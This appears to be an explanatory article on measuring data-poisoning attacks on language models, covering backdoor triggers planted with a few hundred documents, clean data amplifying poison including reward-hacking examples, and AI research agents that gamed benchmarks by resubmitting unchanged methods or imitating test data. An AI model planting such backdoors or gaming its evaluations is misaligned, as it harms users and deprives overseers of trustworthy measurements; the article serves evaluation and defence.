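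The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models, as Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) also report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data also scored close to clean models on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA.

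An overall average easily hides harm to a small group of inputs, which makes the benchmarks' failure, which NYU Langone calls unexpected, less surprising. If 20 of an exam's 1,000 questions concern vaccines, a drop of 20 percentage points on those questions lowers the total score by only 0.4 points.

The format probably matters too. In all three benchmarks, the model chooses from fixed answers, and a model can choose correctly but still repeat a false claim when answering an open question. Memorisation is another possible cause. PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed abstracts, and the Pile includes text from PubMed, so training on the Pile may have exposed a model to the passages behind some of the questions.

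Even without an attack, a language model's exam scores can be a poor guide to how well it diagnoses patients. Artsi and colleagues describe a study of more than 2,400 real patient cases in which the best model's diagnostic accuracy was 16–25 percentage points below physicians', although such models do well on medical board exams. An evaluator looking for medical harm therefore needs open-ended questions, with enough on each subject to score the subjects separately.

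### How many poisoned documents, and on which prompts?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dataset needs proportionally more poison, as expressing the budget as 0.001% of the training text would suggest. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and used three seeds for each combination, which gave 72 models.

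The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number needed therefore lies between 100 and 250 at each size. It could grow by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models, because testing only three document counts can't rule that out. But if the number were proportional to the amount of clean text, it would have grown more than twentyfold. Evaluators should report the number of poisoned documents as well as their share, since the share alone would make the attack on the largest model look much harder than it was.

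Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success with 300 held-out prompts, each the opening of a document from the Pile. Every model continued each opening with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the two continuations. Perplexity measures how hard each token is to predict from the text before it, so it is very high for random tokens. The researchers counted an average increase of more than 50 with the trigger as a success. Models with 250 poisoned documents in their training data ended training with increases above 200.

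This measure needs no judge, and the continuations without the trigger show whether the model still writes normally. But the test prompts have the same form as the poisoned documents, which also put the trigger after the opening of a Pile document and then added gibberish. The experiment shows that the trigger works after unfamiliar text, but not that it works in a question to a chatbot, which would be a held-out task. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers give a chatbot before releasing it.

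"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" also tests poisoning during fine-tuning, using the instruction-following model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The harmful questions used for testing were separate from those used for training, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer complied. As in the paper's pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

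Souly and colleagues also measured how often the model behaved normally with no trigger and with a similar-looking phrase, because the attack's success rate alone would not have shown how precise the backdoor was. The rate of normal behavior stayed high in both cases.

The timing of the test can also change the result. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and this backdoor slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. An evaluator should test the model people will use, after all of its training.

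### Why poison tested alone can look harmless

In those experiments, mixing clean data with the poison made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poison had almost no effect until they added clean data. In one case, they told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and asked it ordinary questions.

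The copy never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists for other users or no named user, written without the German instruction, it answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael. It never did so on the control prompts, which used other names or no name.

Longer training does not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data gave at most 4%.

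The paper reports similar results in other settings. One test used obsolete American bird names as poison. The reward-hacking test used examples of an assistant exploiting the way a task was graded, under a system prompt that asked it to. An image test used images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7.

| Poison | What the test counted when the trigger was present | Poison without contrasting clean data | With contrasting clean data |
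|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Answers in the style of a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking | Answers that a judge called misaligned | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits | Images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists links German to the task of continuing numbers, because the task and the name always appear together. An ordinary question doesn't involve that task, so the model answers in English. Clean lists for other users show that the task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this with a simple regression model:

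```
L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c) )
```

L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same task, but it stays at 3% if the clean examples are unrelated.

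The experimental results broadly match the formula. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to 0%. In the reward-hacking test, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with closely matching clean data, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems. However, the formula does not account for one of the two language models learning to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

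The reward-hacking result is weaker evidence than the German one. The paper reports each run, including those with only poisoned data, at the point in training where its misalignment rate was highest. This tends to overstate the rates, but since it affects both sets of runs, the comparison between 6.7% and 15.7% is fairer than either figure alone. In the bird-name test, Clarke and colleagues found that their judge was lenient, which may have inflated the 71.9%. But the same judge gave low rates on prompts with other names, so leniency alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

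The choice of test inputs also affects whether poison looks harmless. In the image test, the patch nearly always made the classifier read the digits 0 to 4 as 7, with or without contrasting clean data. An evaluator who tested only those digits would have missed the effect of the clean data.

Mixing in clean data doesn't always strengthen poison. In earlier work the paper cites, it had little effect or weakened the attack, and the paper's own language-model experiments covered only two small models. An evaluator who can't predict whether clean data will strengthen or weaken the poison should test it in the mixture the victim will use and at a few other levels of dilution. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so the screen's result can't be used to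 measure damage.

### Benchmarks for optimising and benchmarks for testing

A similar problem arises in research on safety training. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Unlike poisoners, the agents were trying to improve models' behaviour, a task the researchers had set them. But they used benchmark scores to refine their training data and methods, so a high score could reflect a better-behaved model or a good fit to the benchmark. A poisoner's score can likewise mix real harm with fit to the benchmark.

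For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents optimised for three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another hidden from them. The method with the best score on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one in all ten cases. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further tests. They acknowledge that this made it a validation set, so their final test was Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. Anthropic cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

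According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the report, the data belonged to a separate user account whose files the agents could not read. The agents submitted trained models to an evaluator program, which returned only aggregate scores.

Agents could overfit the benchmarks they optimised without seeing the test examples, because they could still adapt to the scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's argument that an agent cannot overfit a benchmark if it never sees the test examples is therefore too strong for these benchmarks. They warn in the web version that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. They also found that optimising a single benchmark did not produce a result that generalised.

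The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark used to score them. Evaluators of poisoning should therefore search each finished set of poisoned data for text that resembles the test prompts.

### A small design

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a set of poisoned documents makes a medical model give more harmful advice about medicines.

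1. Make a list of topics, such as individual medicines, and a list of templates, such as a patient's question or a request for a leaflet. Use some of each while developing the test, and build the final prompts only from the others. With 40 topics and five templates, there are 200 final prompts. The evaluator writes them from scratch and keeps them private, so that they cannot already be in the training data.
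2. Train five models on the clean text plus the poison. Train five clean controls in the same way, with ordinary documents about the same subjects in place of the poison. Otherwise the evaluator could mistake the effect of reading more about medicines for the effect of false claims.
3. Collect one answer to each prompt from every model, which gives 1,000 answers from the poisoned models and 1,000 from the controls. Shuffle them and remove anything that identifies the model.
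4. Use one judge during development and a second, from another developer, for the final scores.
5. Ask medically trained people to label a random sample of the answers, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
6. Calculate the difference between poisoned and clean models for each topic, and base the uncertainty on how much those differences vary.

The human labels matter because a judge's mistakes can shrink or inflate the damage. Let h be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake:

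```
flagged share = s × h + f × (1 − h)
```

If a checker catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, for both clean and poisoned models, a true rise in harmful answers from 3% to 13% appears as a rise of 8.5 points instead of 10. But poison can also change a model's style, for example by making its answers more blunt. If that raised the false-positive rate to 10% for the poisoned models only, the measured rise would be about 12.9 points. NYU Langone reports that a fact-checking tool caught 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models. This figure estimates the tool's detection rate, but an evaluator would also need its false-positive rate to correct a measured rate.

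People can check 400 of the 2,000 answers and correct each group separately. Suppose they get these results:

| | Poisoned models | Clean controls |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the second judge flags | 150 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Harmful answers among the flagged ones that people read | 70 of 100 | 30 of 80 |
| Harmful answers among the unflagged ones that people read | 2 of 100 | 1 of 120 |
| Corrected share of harmful answers | 12.2% | 3.8% |

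For the poisoned models, the corrected share of harmful answers is 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 2%, or 12.2%. The damage is therefore about 8.4 points, compared with 7 based on the judge's labels alone. The harm that the judge misses is the least certain part of this estimate. Two harmful answers among 100 unflagged ones are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, which would add between 0.2 and 6 points to the poisoned models' total. If the evaluator can have more answers labeled, most of them should be unflagged ones.

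### Why more prompts may not help

Rounding the two rates to 12% and 4% gives a damage of 8 points. If all 1,000 pairs of answers were independent, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the 95% interval would run from about 5.6 to 10.4. But a model that has learned a false claim about one medicine will probably repeat it under several templates, and all five poisoned models read the same false documents. For equal numbers of answers on each topic, a better formula is:

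```
SE = √( (V / N) × (1 + (m − 1) × r) )
```

V is the variance of one pair's difference, here about 0.144 if the two models' errors are independent. N is the number of pairs, m is the number of pairs per topic, and r is the correlation between differences on the same topic. With 25 pairs per topic and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 4.3 points and the interval runs from about −0.5 to 16.5, so the same answers no longer rule out zero damage.

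Using 50 templates rather than five would require ten times as many answers but lower the standard error only from 4.33 to 4.25 points. If the evaluator instead wrote one prompt for each of 200 topics, the number of answers would stay at 1,000 per group and the standard error would fall to 2.1 points. The interval would run from about 4 to 12.

The evaluator doesn't need to know r, because a bootstrap that resamples whole topics, with all their answers, accounts for the correlation. It doesn't account for variation across new templates, and five templates are too few to show how much the damage depends on the form of a question. Spreading many templates across the 200 topics would help. The evaluator should also report each model's result separately, because one anomalous training run out of five could produce much of the average difference.
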